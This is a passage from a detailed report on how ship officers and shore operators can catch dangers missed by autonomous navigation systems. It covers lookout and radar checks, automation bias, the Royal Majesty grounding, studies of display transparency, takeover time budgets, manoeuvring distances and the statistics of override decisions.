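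She can check the boat's bearing without a compass by standing still while the ship holds its heading and lining the boat up with the edge of a window frame. A steady bearing indicates a collision risk only if the distance is also falling, since a vessel moving directly away keeps a steady bearing too. Without radar, she can judge the distance from the boat's apparent size, which doubles when the distance halves. Under the COLREGs, a very large ship or a tow may be dangerous even when its bearing changes appreciably.

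A ship's radar can show echoes as well as the symbols that tracking software lays over them. In the earlier radar example, the software almost never tracked the small boat at 4 miles, where the radar detected it on 10% of sweeps. If the antenna turns 25 times a minute, the boat still leaves two or three echoes a minute on the screen. With the radar set to leave trails, these echoes build up over several minutes into a broken line, which random noise seldom does. A patient officer can thus find a boat that the software has rejected, unless she hides its echoes by turning up the clutter suppression to get a cleaner picture. A boat in the radar shadow of a mast returns no echo, but turning the ship a few degrees moves the shadow away while the boat stays on the same compass bearing.

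The officer checks the ship's own position by taking compass bearings of two or three charted landmarks and drawing them on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. The officer can also use the distance and bearing of a headland on radar. If spoofing has shifted the displayed position by 0.52 miles, as in the earlier example, the observed bearing of a lighthouse 5 miles away at right angles to the shift will differ by almost 6 degrees from its charted bearing from the displayed position. This check can reveal that the system is placing AIS vessels wrongly, but it will not find a trawler that the system has missed. Far from land, the officer has to rely on the depth of water or a second, independent positioning system.

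The last check is to compare the view from the window with the target list. An officer can catch a vessel the system has missed by checking that each vessel she sees from the window is on the list. If she starts from the list instead and looks for each vessel outside, she will catch false positions and listed vessels that do not exist, but not omissions.

### What an operator ashore can still check

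Most of these checks become weaker in a remote operations centre, and some disappear.

| Check | On the bridge | In a remote operations centre |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Naked eye and binoculars, in every direction | Only where a camera points, at the camera's resolution, while the link holds |
| Listening | From the bridge wing | Only if the ship has microphones and sends the sound |
| Steady bearing | Compass, or a mark on the window | Possible on a fixed camera, if the operator also has the ship's heading |
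| Radar echoes | On the ship's own radar screen | Only if the ship sends the radar image as well as the tracks |
| Position fix | Landmarks by eye or radar | Possible from camera or radar images |
| Vessels in sight against the list | The eye is independent of the sensors | Fog or glare on a lens can spoil both the video and the list |

How well a remote operator can check the system depends largely on what data the designers chose to send from the ship. If the control centre receives only finished tracks, the operator has nothing to compare them with. Good video helps in clear weather, but it comes from the same cameras that the detection software uses, so the operator will often be unable to see objects that the software fails to detect.

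Whether an operator notices a missed danger also depends on the operator's job. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which draws on 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, distinguishes two supervisory roles. A backup operator evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator stands by until the system explicitly asks for help. Only the backup operator has a chance of finding a vessel the system has missed. Seafarers who rest in their cabins while the bridge is empty are in the same position as the passive operator, even though they are aboard the ship.

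### Why people stop noticing

A crew with all of these checks available may still fail to use them, most simply because attention fades. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s with a clock hand that moved in even steps and very occasionally jumped twice as far. The people watching it missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. Crews looking for vessels that an ANS has missed probably do worse, because whole watches can go by without one.

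According to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch similarly wrote in its July 2025 annual report that people make poor monitors, find other things to do when they have too little stimulation, and can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to trouble. Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops autonomous ship controls, concludes that an electronic lookout is most useful on the open sea in good weather, when people are bored and little changes. He is right about the boredom, but his proposal includes leaving the bridge unattended at such times, which would remove the only person who could notice what the electronic lookout misses.

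A second person on the bridge seems to help. In a bridge simulator set in the Dover Strait, chief officers reacted significantly faster and performed better with a lookout beside them than without one, according to *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*. Lookouts also do things that aren't written down. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant quoted by MarineLink, describes them stepping in when the officer is distracted. The Japanese plan to replace one of the two watchkeepers with the system would remove the person who provides this check.

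Even an alert officer can be "out of the loop", watching a process without taking part in it. Situational awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews ashore, includes several studies that use this model and concludes that maintaining such awareness is tiring. An officer who steers the ship herself has to do all three to choose a course, but when an ANS steers, she can get through a watch doing only the first. She may see a trawler clearly and never work out that it will be under the bow in six minutes, because the system has been making those projections for months.

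Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. It can lead a person to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave none. When the display is empty, the second error is the main concern, and a short calculation shows how a sensible officer can make it.

Suppose an officer glimpses a speck that she thinks is equally likely to be a boat or a breaking wave, and the display shows nothing there. If the system detects 95% of vessels at that distance, the chance that the speck is a boat falls from 50% to about 5%. If it detects only half of small boats without transponders, the chance falls only to 33%. (With a miss rate m, the chance is m/(1 + m).) An officer who knows only the system's overall record will reasonably dismiss the speck, but she will be wrong to do so. Rule 7 requires her to treat any doubt as a risk of collision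 anyway.

People sometimes trust machines too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students followed a collision-avoidance aid's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. When it advised a left turn, against the rule they had learned, they followed it only 63% of the time. This distrust made them less safe. But the aid gave a recommendation on every trial, and its mistakes could show up in the result. When an ANS misses a boat that passes half a mile away, usually nobody finds out. The crew therefore lose trust in the system because of the false alarms they notice, but not because of these misses.

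### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The best-known case of a crew explaining away such evidence is a grounding in which the bridge equipment showed the wrong position for the ship. On 10 June 1995 the Panamanian passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The watch officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

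The satellite antenna's cable had separated within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, calculating the position from the ship's heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It displayed "DR" in small type and kept sending positions to the autopilot, which used them as if they were accurate. Over the next day and a half the ship drifted off its route at an average of about half a knot, which nobody on a bridge can feel.

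The officers had a second positioning system on board, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and would have shown the error. They plotted the satellite position every hour but didn't compare it with the Loran-C position. On the evening of the grounding, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. An echo appeared on the radar at about the right time and place, but it came from a different buoy, well to the west of the one he expected. He couldn't see the buoy because of the sun's glare on the water, and he took the echo as confirmation.

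The second officer took over the watch and waited for the next buoy. It never appeared, but he told the master that he had seen it. He later told investigators that the satellite position showed the ship on its track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported lights that did not fit the expected position, and later blue and white water ahead, but he did not change course after either report.

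Each of these cues had an innocent explanation, but each explanation relied on the displayed position, which the cue should have made the officers doubt. The officers were looking and the lookouts did their job, but they observed nothing that the officers would have accepted as proof that the display was wrong. Comparing the displayed position with the Loran-C position, with a rule that a difference of more than a mile indicated a problem, could have provided that proof at any hour of the voyage.

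In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, the NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on the bridge system's automated features first among the probable causes. It also blamed the company for failing to prepare its officers for that system. Both findings seem fair, because the receiver did display its fault, but as a two-letter code that an officer would have had to know about and look for.

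The officer in the fishing-boat example could easily be in the second officer's position. If she believes the display, she may think the boat is farther away than it is or moving clear, or she may assume that the ANS has planned a turn. She should decide what would count as evidence against the display before she sees anything.

### A collision without a dedicated lookout

Crews can also fail to keep a good lookout when they have less automation to rely on than the Royal Majesty's crew did. On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong struck the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored 14 nautical miles north-east of Spurn Head, England. One person died, according to MAIB's *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025). The tanker was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel, and the fire spread to containers on the Solong.

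Visibility in the area was patchy, varying between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, according to MAIB's interim report, quoted in gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. According to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*, the tanker's second officer was on watch, and its operator, Crowley, replied that ships at anchor have different requirements from ships under way and that the tanker had met them. MAIB stressed that its findings were preliminary.

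So this is evidence of a missing lookout more than of a lookout who failed to see. At 0.25 miles a lookout might not have helped much, since a ship doing 16 knots covers that distance in under a minute. Radar was the more important check. A loaded tanker is a large steel object with a strong echo, the kind of target an ANS detects most easily, and a working system would probably have listed it.

Together, the trawler case and the collision suggest that people and machines tend to miss different things. The software has trouble detecting small, unusual or badly lit objects, while people have trouble paying attention to ordinary ones for hours. Each can therefore catch much of what the other misses, but only if a ship with an ANS still has someone keeping a careful lookout. If the shipowner uses the system as a reason to reduce the watch, the ship becomes less likely to miss what people miss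 but more likely to miss what the software misses.

### Experiments with more transparent displays

An obvious remedy is to show the crew more of the information the system is using. Many displays show mainly a conclusion, such as a planned course line. A straight line may mean that the system is tracking a nearby trawler and predicts it will pass clear, or that the system isn't tracking the trawler at all.

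Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. For his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe of the classification society DNV observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they would need to know, developed display designs with five, and tested the result on 34.

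Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, explain how they built the displays. They worked backwards through the system's reasoning, on the theory that a supervisor first wants to know what the ship will do. All the information appears on or beside a radar picture:

- The basic layer shows the decision: the planned track over the next three steps of six minutes each, the coming turn, and whether the ship intends to give way.
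- A further layer shows the analysis. It highlights the ships that the system considers important, labels their type and the kind of encounter, and marks where the ship has room to manoeuvre.
- The fullest layer adds the inputs. Every target that the system has registered gets a green circle and a provisional type, and tables at the side show the state of the sensors.

Only the fullest display layer would directly help the officer notice a target that the system has missed. It circles every registered target, so an echo without a circle is one that the system has not registered. With less information on the screen, a boat without a label could be one that the system has detected and classified as harmless.

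*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, using displays with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situational awareness without increasing their mental workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning.

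Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that the more transparent displays cancelled out its effect on understanding of the system's reasoning. The researchers advise developers to be careful about using the transparency principle where time is short.

These results are encouraging for a supervisor who wants to follow what the system is doing, but they don't show that she would notice what it had left out. The navigators' task was to interpret the system's information. Van de Merwe and colleagues kept weather and technical failures out of the traffic situations they designed, and included only one ship on a collision course in each. A navigator could score very well by understanding the system's information, even if that information was incomplete. To test the fishing-boat case, someone would have to delete a vessel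 from the system's list, leave it visible through the window or on the radar, and measure how many navigators found it and how soon.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 articles and found mixed effects on workload. In one experiment, people looked at the display for longer when it showed more information. In another, they rated the work as more demanding, apparently because there was more text to read. Other experiments found no difference in workload, or a reduction.

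Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on the control of industrial plant. Transparency helped in the two experiments that dealt with automation of individual components, but the benefit did not reappear in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures by itself. An autonomous navigation system is more like the automation in the third experiment than in the other two.

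Pharmer and colleagues tested two simpler forms of transparency on students. In their first experiment, they told 72 psychology undergraduates which factors a navigation aid took into account, including the collision regulations. The students then used the aid in 40 simplified online encounters. It gave the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 encounters that called for a turn. The students made better use of its advice and steered more safely than those in an earlier experiment. In the second experiment, half of the participants also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation, which made no difference.

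Students at home are very different from officers on a bridge, but the contrast suggests that a crew may gain more from a plain briefing before the voyage than from another number on the screen. For the speck on the water, the briefing could say, "This system misses about half of the small boats without transponders." A manufacturer would find that awkward to print and would need test results to support it.

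Transparency may also have a drawback. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate but also more dependent on it. That dependence helps when the system is right, but an officer who can follow the reasoning behind many correct turns may be less inclined to check the next one.

### What seafarers think of such systems

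Seafarers seem well aware of this danger. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of students, graduates and other professionals, conducted through the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

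The participants looked at still images of two encounters, one straightforward and one crowded, with a fishing boat and a buoy close by. They described what they would do, then saw what a "maritime assistant" had decided, with a simple graphic showing how much speed and rudder had counted in the decision. They rated the assistant on scales from 1 to 5. They mostly disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable (median 2), but were neutral on whether it deserved their confidence (median 3). Trust was nearly the same in both encounters. Few said the assistant had changed what they meant to do.

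The study found no significant difference in trust by age or sea time, though with 66 people it could easily have missed a moderate one. In the crowded encounter, the difference between age groups was fairly close to significant (p = 0.062).

Participants said they welcomed the assistant as an extra tool for building situational awareness and supporting young officers. They worried about faulty sensors, false satellite signals, extra alarms and, above all, overreliance. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Others expected that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, a loss of skill that takes years to show.

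Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, found a similar attitude among 19 Swedish navigators who worked through three traffic scenarios in a full bridge simulator, with and without a system that suggests manoeuvres. They regarded the system as an adviser and as a way to picture how a situation might develop. People who use software this way still make the decisions themselves, which they don't have to do when an ANS steers, and this gives them some protection against being out of the loop.

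Such opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. The assistant in the Antwerp survey was always right, so participants never had to notice an error, and the images were static. Pharmer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much their students trusted the aid and how often they followed it. An officer who sincerely describes the risks of overreliance in a questionnaire may still rely on the system as much as anyone else during a night watch.

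### Would marking the registered targets expose the missing one?

In the fishing-boat case, the officer will probably notice that the system has missed the boat, provided she compares the display with the view from the window. She can see one boat outside and none on the display, so the discrepancy takes a few seconds to find. Because the display marks every target the system has registered, she can tell that the system hasn't detected the boat, rather than detected it and classified it as harmless.

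A missed vessel is harder to notice in crowded water, because people easily spot something that stands out but often fail to see that one of twenty things lacks a mark. Suppose an officer takes 3 seconds to match one vessel with the display and repeats the comparison for every vessel in sight every 3 minutes, in which time the ship covers 0.9 miles. With 4 vessels in sight, this takes 12 seconds, or 7% of her time. With 20, it takes a minute, or a third of her time. An operator ashore watching three ships in such traffic would have no time for anything else. These figures are illustrative, but they fit the conclusion of Øie and colleagues that one operator could not constantly watch three ships.

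Designers can make the comparison easier by circling each registered echo on the radar image, or drawing a box around each registered vessel on the camera image, so that the officer does not have to look back and forth. The operators in Christensen's harbour trial asked for labels on the camera image for much the same reason. But the boxes also draw the eye to vessels the system has already found, so a faint boat between two bright boxes may be easier to overlook than it would be without them.

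The marks also can't reveal a boat that doesn't show up in the window, the radar image or the video. In thick fog off Hokkaido, a wooden boat with a weak echo may be missing from all three, and the officer will then see no mismatch between the display and the image. In clear daylight, a match between the window and the list is good evidence that the system hasn't missed a boat, but at night in fog she learns little from it and has to rely on speed, sound and distance from the fishing grounds.

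## How much time there is to take over

In clear weather the officer might see the trawler from 3 miles away, and in fog she might first hear it at half a mile. The ANS shows no countdown in either case, so she has to work out how long she has and whether that is enough time for the response she plans.

### The time budget

The time available is the distance to the boat divided by the closing speed, the rate at which that distance shrinks. The time needed is how long the crew takes to notice the boat, assess whether it is on a collision course, decide what to do, take control from the autonomous navigation system, and manoeuvre until the ship is clear.

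Noticing uses up distance before anyone can start counting. The other four parts set the latest range for action, the distance at which the officer must already have seen the boat and begun to respond:

latest range for action = closing speed × (assessing + deciding + transferring + manoeuvring)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the trawler has stopped and is drifting while it hauls its net, so the closing speed is the ship's own 18 knots, or 0.3 miles a minute. Suppose also that company rules tell the officer to call the master, who needs 3 minutes to reach the bridge, understand the situation and decide. Transferring control takes half a minute and the turn takes 4 minutes. The 3 minutes come from a survey of masters, the half minute is a guess, and the 4 minutes are an assumption that ship trials can check.

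The total is 7.5 minutes, so the officer has to see the boat when it is at least 2.25 miles away. If she sees it at 3 miles, she has 10 minutes, which leaves 2.5 minutes to spare. If she sees it at 2 miles, she has 6 minutes 40 seconds and is 50 seconds short. An officer who assesses the situation in 1 minute and acts alone needs 5.5 minutes, or 1.65 miles.

| Who decides | Minutes to assess and decide | Latest range | To spare if seen at 3 miles | To spare if seen at 2 miles |
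|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 1 | 1.65 miles | 4 min 30 s | 1 min 10 s |
| Master, average response | 3 | 2.25 miles | 2 min 30 s | 50 s short |
| Master, slower response | 5 | 2.85 miles | 30 s | 2 min 50 s short |
| Master, slowest in the survey | 10 | 4.35 miles | 4 min 30 s short | 7 min 50 s short |

The officer can call the master and still be able to act alone. The transfer and the turn together take 4.5 minutes, during which the boat closes 1.35 miles. If she calls when the boat is 2 miles away, it will be 1.35 miles away 2 minutes 10 seconds later. If the master isn't ready by then, she has to start without him, assuming she has the authority.

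She also can't spend long on the steady-bearing check. At 2 miles, one minute is enough to tell a collision course from a pass half a mile clear. If she watches for three minutes, the boat will be 1.1 miles away and she will have 3 minutes 40 seconds left, but the transfer and turn take 4 minutes 30 seconds.

All these ranges depend on the closing speed. They double for a ship coming the other way at 18 knots, to 3.3 miles if the officer acts alone and 4.5 miles if she waits for the master. They fall to a third of the original ranges for a 12-knot ship that she is overtaking.

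### Turning and stopping distances

IMO's *Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) sets limits that new ships of 100 metres or more should meet in trials. The limits are in ship lengths, so it is easy to work out how much distance a 200-metre ship might need.

| Trial | Limit in ship lengths | Distance for a 200-metre ship |
|---|---|---|
| Travel along the old course until the heading has changed by 90 degrees, rudder hard over | 4.5 | 900 m, or 0.49 miles |
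| Travel until the heading has changed by 10 degrees, rudder at 10 degrees | 2.5 | 500 m, or 0.27 miles |
| Stop from full speed, engine full astern | 15 | 3,000 m, or 1.62 miles |

At 18 knots, a ship given a gentle rudder order may take about 54 seconds to turn 10 degrees, and it travels 500 metres in that time.

To check the 4 minutes, suppose the ship runs straight on for 0.15 miles after the rudder order, follows a circle with a radius of half a mile until it has turned through an angle θ, and then steadies on the new course. If the boat was R miles dead ahead when the officer gave the order, the ship passes it at a distance of

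(R − 0.15) · sin θ − 0.5 · (1 − cos θ)

At 18 knots, the ship covers 1.2 miles in four minutes. If the crew orders a 30-degree turn at that distance from the boat, the ship passes 0.46 miles from it at the closest point, about three and a half minutes later. Four minutes is therefore a fair allowance for a moderate turn that clears the boat by nearly half a mile.

An emergency turn needs less time. With the rudder hard over, a ship that only just meets the standards turns 90 degrees within 0.49 miles, the distance it covers in about 1.6 minutes at 18 knots. If an officer needs a minute to assess the danger and half a minute to take control, she can still avoid a boat that she first sees 0.94 miles away. The middle of the ship would pass roughly 200 metres from the boat, a small margin for a ship 200 metres long.

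Stopping is much slower. If the ship loses speed evenly over 3,000 metres (1.62 miles), it takes almost 11 minutes to stop. The boat seen at 2 miles is only 1.55 miles away after the crew has spent a minute and a half assessing the risk and transferring control, so the ship would hit it, although at very low speed. The standards let national authorities allow very large ships a stopping distance of up to 20 ship lengths. An ore carrier like the one in the Korean study of an unmanned bridge would be around 340 metres long, so 20 lengths would be 3.7 miles.

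Ships run these trials in deep, calm water. In shallow water the turning circle can be much wider, and wind can help or hinder the turn. Many ships turn and stop well within the limits, so an officer should use her own ship's trial results, which are normally on a poster in the wheelhouse.

### How quickly masters say they respond

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used conventional ships as a stand-in for autonomous ones. They reasoned that a conventional ship already runs by itself from the point of view of a master resting in a cabin, until the officer of the watch calls for help. They surveyed 47 master mariners online about such calls, and 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, an average of about 11 times each.

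The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions, compared with 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. They recalled needing 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency call and having 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful call, which was most often about avoiding a collision, they recalled needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1.

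That left an average of 5 minutes once the master was ready to act. The transfer and turn in the fishing-boat example would take 4.5 of those minutes.

The masters were no quicker in the most stressful calls, when they had less time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest this is because a caller has no time to explain the whole situation, so masters hurry to every call and judge its urgency when they arrive. More experienced masters did not seem to respond faster either, as the correlation between response time and years of service was practically zero.

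Some masters said they needed longer than the average. Nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency. A ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. The longest emergency estimate was 10 minutes, and the longest routine one was 30.

These figures are useful but fairly weak evidence. The masters' times were recalled or estimated rather than measured. The masters volunteered after shipping companies and seafarers' associations passed on the invitation, and only 37 answered every question. The paper is also inconsistent about what the times include. The survey question covered both reaching the bridge and gaining situational awareness, but according to the discussion, the answers leave out the walk, which would make 3 minutes too short.

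A larger problem is that in all of these cases, someone on the bridge had already noticed something and called the master. In the most stressful events, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as fully effective. Only 18 said the same of the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment, and 11 said these did not help at all. A master who arrives on an unmanned bridge would have only the equipment to learn from.

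### Measurements in ship simulators

The survey counts time only from when somebody has noticed the danger. Chan, Pazouki and Norman (2020), in *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers*, measured how long it takes to notice. They put 36 cadets and 14 junior officers in charge of a simulated 215-metre bulk carrier at 14 knots and gave them paperwork to do during three 20-minute watches. Two of the watches included a fault that set off no alarm at first.

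In one scenario, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard, and both the radar and the stars outside showed the ship turning. In the other, the gyrocompass drifted by 3 degrees a minute and the ship turned with it, while the heading display and radar still showed a course due north. Participants could notice this only by checking something else, such as the magnetic compass, the second gyrocompass or the movements of other ships. If nobody corrected the course, an off-course alarm eventually sounded.

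| Fault | Alarm sounded after | Fastest reaction | Reacted before the alarm | Reacted only after it | Did not react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder offset | 236 s | 60 s | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Gyrocompass drift | 414 s | 213 s | 16% | 14% | 70% |

The gyrocompass fault is the better comparison for a missed trawler, because the main display looked normal. When the exercise ended 11 minutes after the fault began, 70% of the participants had not reacted, so the median time to react must be longer than 11 minutes. A ship at 18 knots covers 3.3 nautical miles in that time. Averaging only the times of those who did react would understate the delay, because it leaves out the slowest participants.

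Inexperience explains only part of this result, since half of the 14 qualified officers also failed to react to the gyrocompass fault. The experiment shows that noticing a problem can take longer than all the other stages together. But its times don't apply to the trawler, because no collision was imminent in the experiment and a boat straight ahead is probably easier to notice than a slow change of course.

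*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment for operators ashore. The 32 participants were either navigators or video-game players, and each dealt with two critical events in a simulator. In the first, the automation detected the event and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the event and take over without a request, as the officer must with the trawler.

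Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had 20 seconds instead of 60, and when they had no decision-support system. Monitoring for 30 minutes instead of 5 affected their boredom but made little difference to their performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

The vessels were autonomous ferries, according to the experiment's published dataset, and the time windows suit small craft. In 20 seconds a large ship at 18 knots travels 185 metres, less than its own length, and no operator could turn it clear in that time. So the study is good evidence about what makes a takeover harder, but it is little help in estimating how many minutes an operator needs for a large ship. The half hour of monitoring was also much shorter than a watch.

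The view from the ship may also affect the timing. Zhang and colleagues describe a bridge simulator test in which an operator worked first with radar alone, then with radar and a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a safer manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply. The operator also said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment.

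Under one proposal in the same review, a single operator would look after six ships in quiet open water and inspect each for about 10 minutes every hour. Suppose a drifting boat becomes visible on one ship's camera at 3 miles. An operator acting alone needs 5.5 minutes to respond, so they have to see the boat within the first 4.5. If it appears at a random moment, the chance that an inspection overlaps with those 4.5 minutes is (10 + 4.5)/60, or 24%. In about three cases out of four, the operator would be looking at other ships until it was too late for the planned turn. The inspections would therefore be a poor safeguard against objects the system misses, though the proposal could still work in waters where the system reliably detects everything.

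### Why results from cars transfer poorly

Researchers have measured takeovers in cars far more often than on ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they request a takeover. In one analysis of 520 cases, takeovers took 2.72 seconds on average, and the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Experimenters who tested different time budgets typically recommended 5 to 15 seconds.

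A ship at 18 knots moves 25 metres in 2.72 seconds, which is less than 1% of the 5.5 minutes that the officer in the example needs when she acts alone. A driver in the car studies is already at the wheel, is asked to take over, and steers a vehicle that responds almost at once. On a ship, most of the time is spent on things those studies do not measure, such as getting to the bridge, judging an encounter that develops over several minutes, and waiting for the ship to turn.

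Measures of takeover time also end at different points. Liang and colleagues measure up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. A driver can make this input before understanding the traffic. In one experiment, drivers who had 7 seconds took over after an average of 2.89 seconds, but their situational awareness was still low.

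An officer could make the same mistake with the trawler. She might be able to switch to manual steering and put the wheel over within a few seconds of seeing it, but if she hasn't checked the water to starboard, she may turn towards a vessel that she would have seen with another half minute of looking. The 3 minutes in the survey of masters run until the master is ready to decide, so they include much of the time needed to understand the situation, whereas the seconds in the car studies do not.

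In cars, most people take over fairly quickly but a few take much longer than average, and the same is probably true at sea. Planning for the average would leave those few too little time. In the fishing-boat case, a company that wanted to allow for a master who needs 5 minutes would set the latest range at 2.85 miles instead of 2.25.

People also need time left over after they have taken control. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover times from the recommended time budgets, the remainder averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. But a much longer budget is not always better, because drivers may regard a very early takeover request as a false alarm and ignore it.

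### What early action gains and loses

The officer can use a smaller turn if she starts it farther from the boat. Under the same assumptions about how the ship turns, she needs about 10 degrees to pass half a mile clear if she starts 3 miles away, and about 34 degrees if she starts at 1.2 miles. From 0.8 miles, no turn on that turning circle gets her more than 0.32 miles clear. At 3 miles, she may well turn by more than 10 degrees anyway, so that other ships can see what she is doing. Acting early also leaves time to try again if the transfer fails or another ship does something unexpected.

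The disadvantage is that she has less evidence. A steady bearing proves little at long range, and the ANS may be about to turn by itself. If it usually alters course 3 miles from a small vessel and has done nothing by 2.5 miles, the officer has good reason to suspect that it has missed the vessel. But if it normally waits until 1.5 miles, she can't wait to see whether it turns, because she must act by 1.65 miles. Crews should therefore learn the system's usual turning distance before the voyage.

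While she is still watching the boat, she can call the master, stand by the controls and check the water to starboard without committing to an override. Each of these steps shortens a later stage. Once she has finished assessing, for example, her latest range falls from 1.65 to 1.35 miles.

She could also slow down, but this helps only modestly. The size of a ship's turning circle depends only slightly on its speed, so at 12 knots the turn still requires about 1.2 miles, though it takes longer. Slowing down shortens only the distance the ship covers while people are thinking and transferring control. At 12 knots, the latest range falls from 1.65 to 1.5 miles for an officer acting alone, and from 2.25 to 1.9 miles if she waits for the master. She gains more by slowing down when the human response is slower. Christensen and colleagues, who warn that the time between an alert and an override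 "could be considerable", simulated their small harbour vessel at 1 knot. At that speed, a vessel travels only 15 metres during a 30-second wait, compared with 278 metres at 18 knots.

### When the other ship should give way

In the fishing-boat case, the cargo ship has to keep clear. When the cargo ship is the stand-on vessel, it is harder to judge when to take over, because the ANS should hold course and speed for part of the approach.

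Suppose another 200-metre ship is approaching from the left at right angles, also at 18 knots, on a steady bearing. The ships close at about 25 knots, or 0.42 miles a minute. Either may manoeuvre freely while they are too far apart for a risk of collision to exist. After that, the cargo ship must keep its course and speed until Rule 17 permits it to act. The rule requires it to act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The COLREGs do not give distances for these stages, because the distances depend on the ships and their speeds.

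If the other ship can still avoid the collision with a hard turn until about 2 minutes beforehand, the officer's duty to act begins at a range of roughly 0.85 miles. That is much too late for the moderate turn in the example. Transferring control takes half a minute, which leaves a minute and a half, slightly less than a hard 90-degree turn requires.

To keep the moderate turn available, she has to begin her assessment 5.5 minutes before the collision, at about 2.3 miles, and start taking control at about 1.9 miles. At both distances, the ANS may still be correct to hold its course, and the other ship may just be late to act. If she decides that the other ship isn't going to act, she should normally turn to starboard, because under the COLREGs a stand-on vessel should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side. The other ship would usually also turn to starboard and pass behind her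 ship, so the two turns are less likely to conflict if it acts late.

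## Whether to override: missed dangers and needless interventions

An officer who has seen the trawler in time still has to decide whether to override the ANS. She can be careful and still choose wrongly, because the more readily she overrides, the more often she will do so needlessly.

### Four possible outcomes

| | An override was needed | No override was needed |
|---|---|---|
| The officer overrides | Danger averted (true positive) | Needless intervention (false positive) |
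| The officer leaves the system alone | Missed danger (false negative) | Rightly left alone (true negative) |

An override is "needed" if the ship would have run into danger with the ANS in control. A nearby vessel alone does not mean an override is needed, because the ANS handles most of these encounters correctly.

Sensitivity is the share of needed overrides that the officer makes. Specificity is the share of unneeded ones that she refrains from, and accuracy is the share of all encounters in which she chooses correctly. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives:

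sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

An officer who always overrides has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and one who never overrides has the reverse. Accuracy combines the two measures, but it can be very misleading when needed overrides are rare, as they should be with a decent system. Suppose that 20 encounters out of 2,000 need an override. An officer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity averts 18 dangers, misses 2 and intervenes needlessly 99 times, so her accuracy is just under 95%. An officer who never overrides has an accuracy of 99%, despite missing all 20 dangers.

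Only 18 of the first officer's 117 overrides were needed. Whether she was too nervous depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless override, so a company can't judge that from the counts alone.

### How sure the officer has to be

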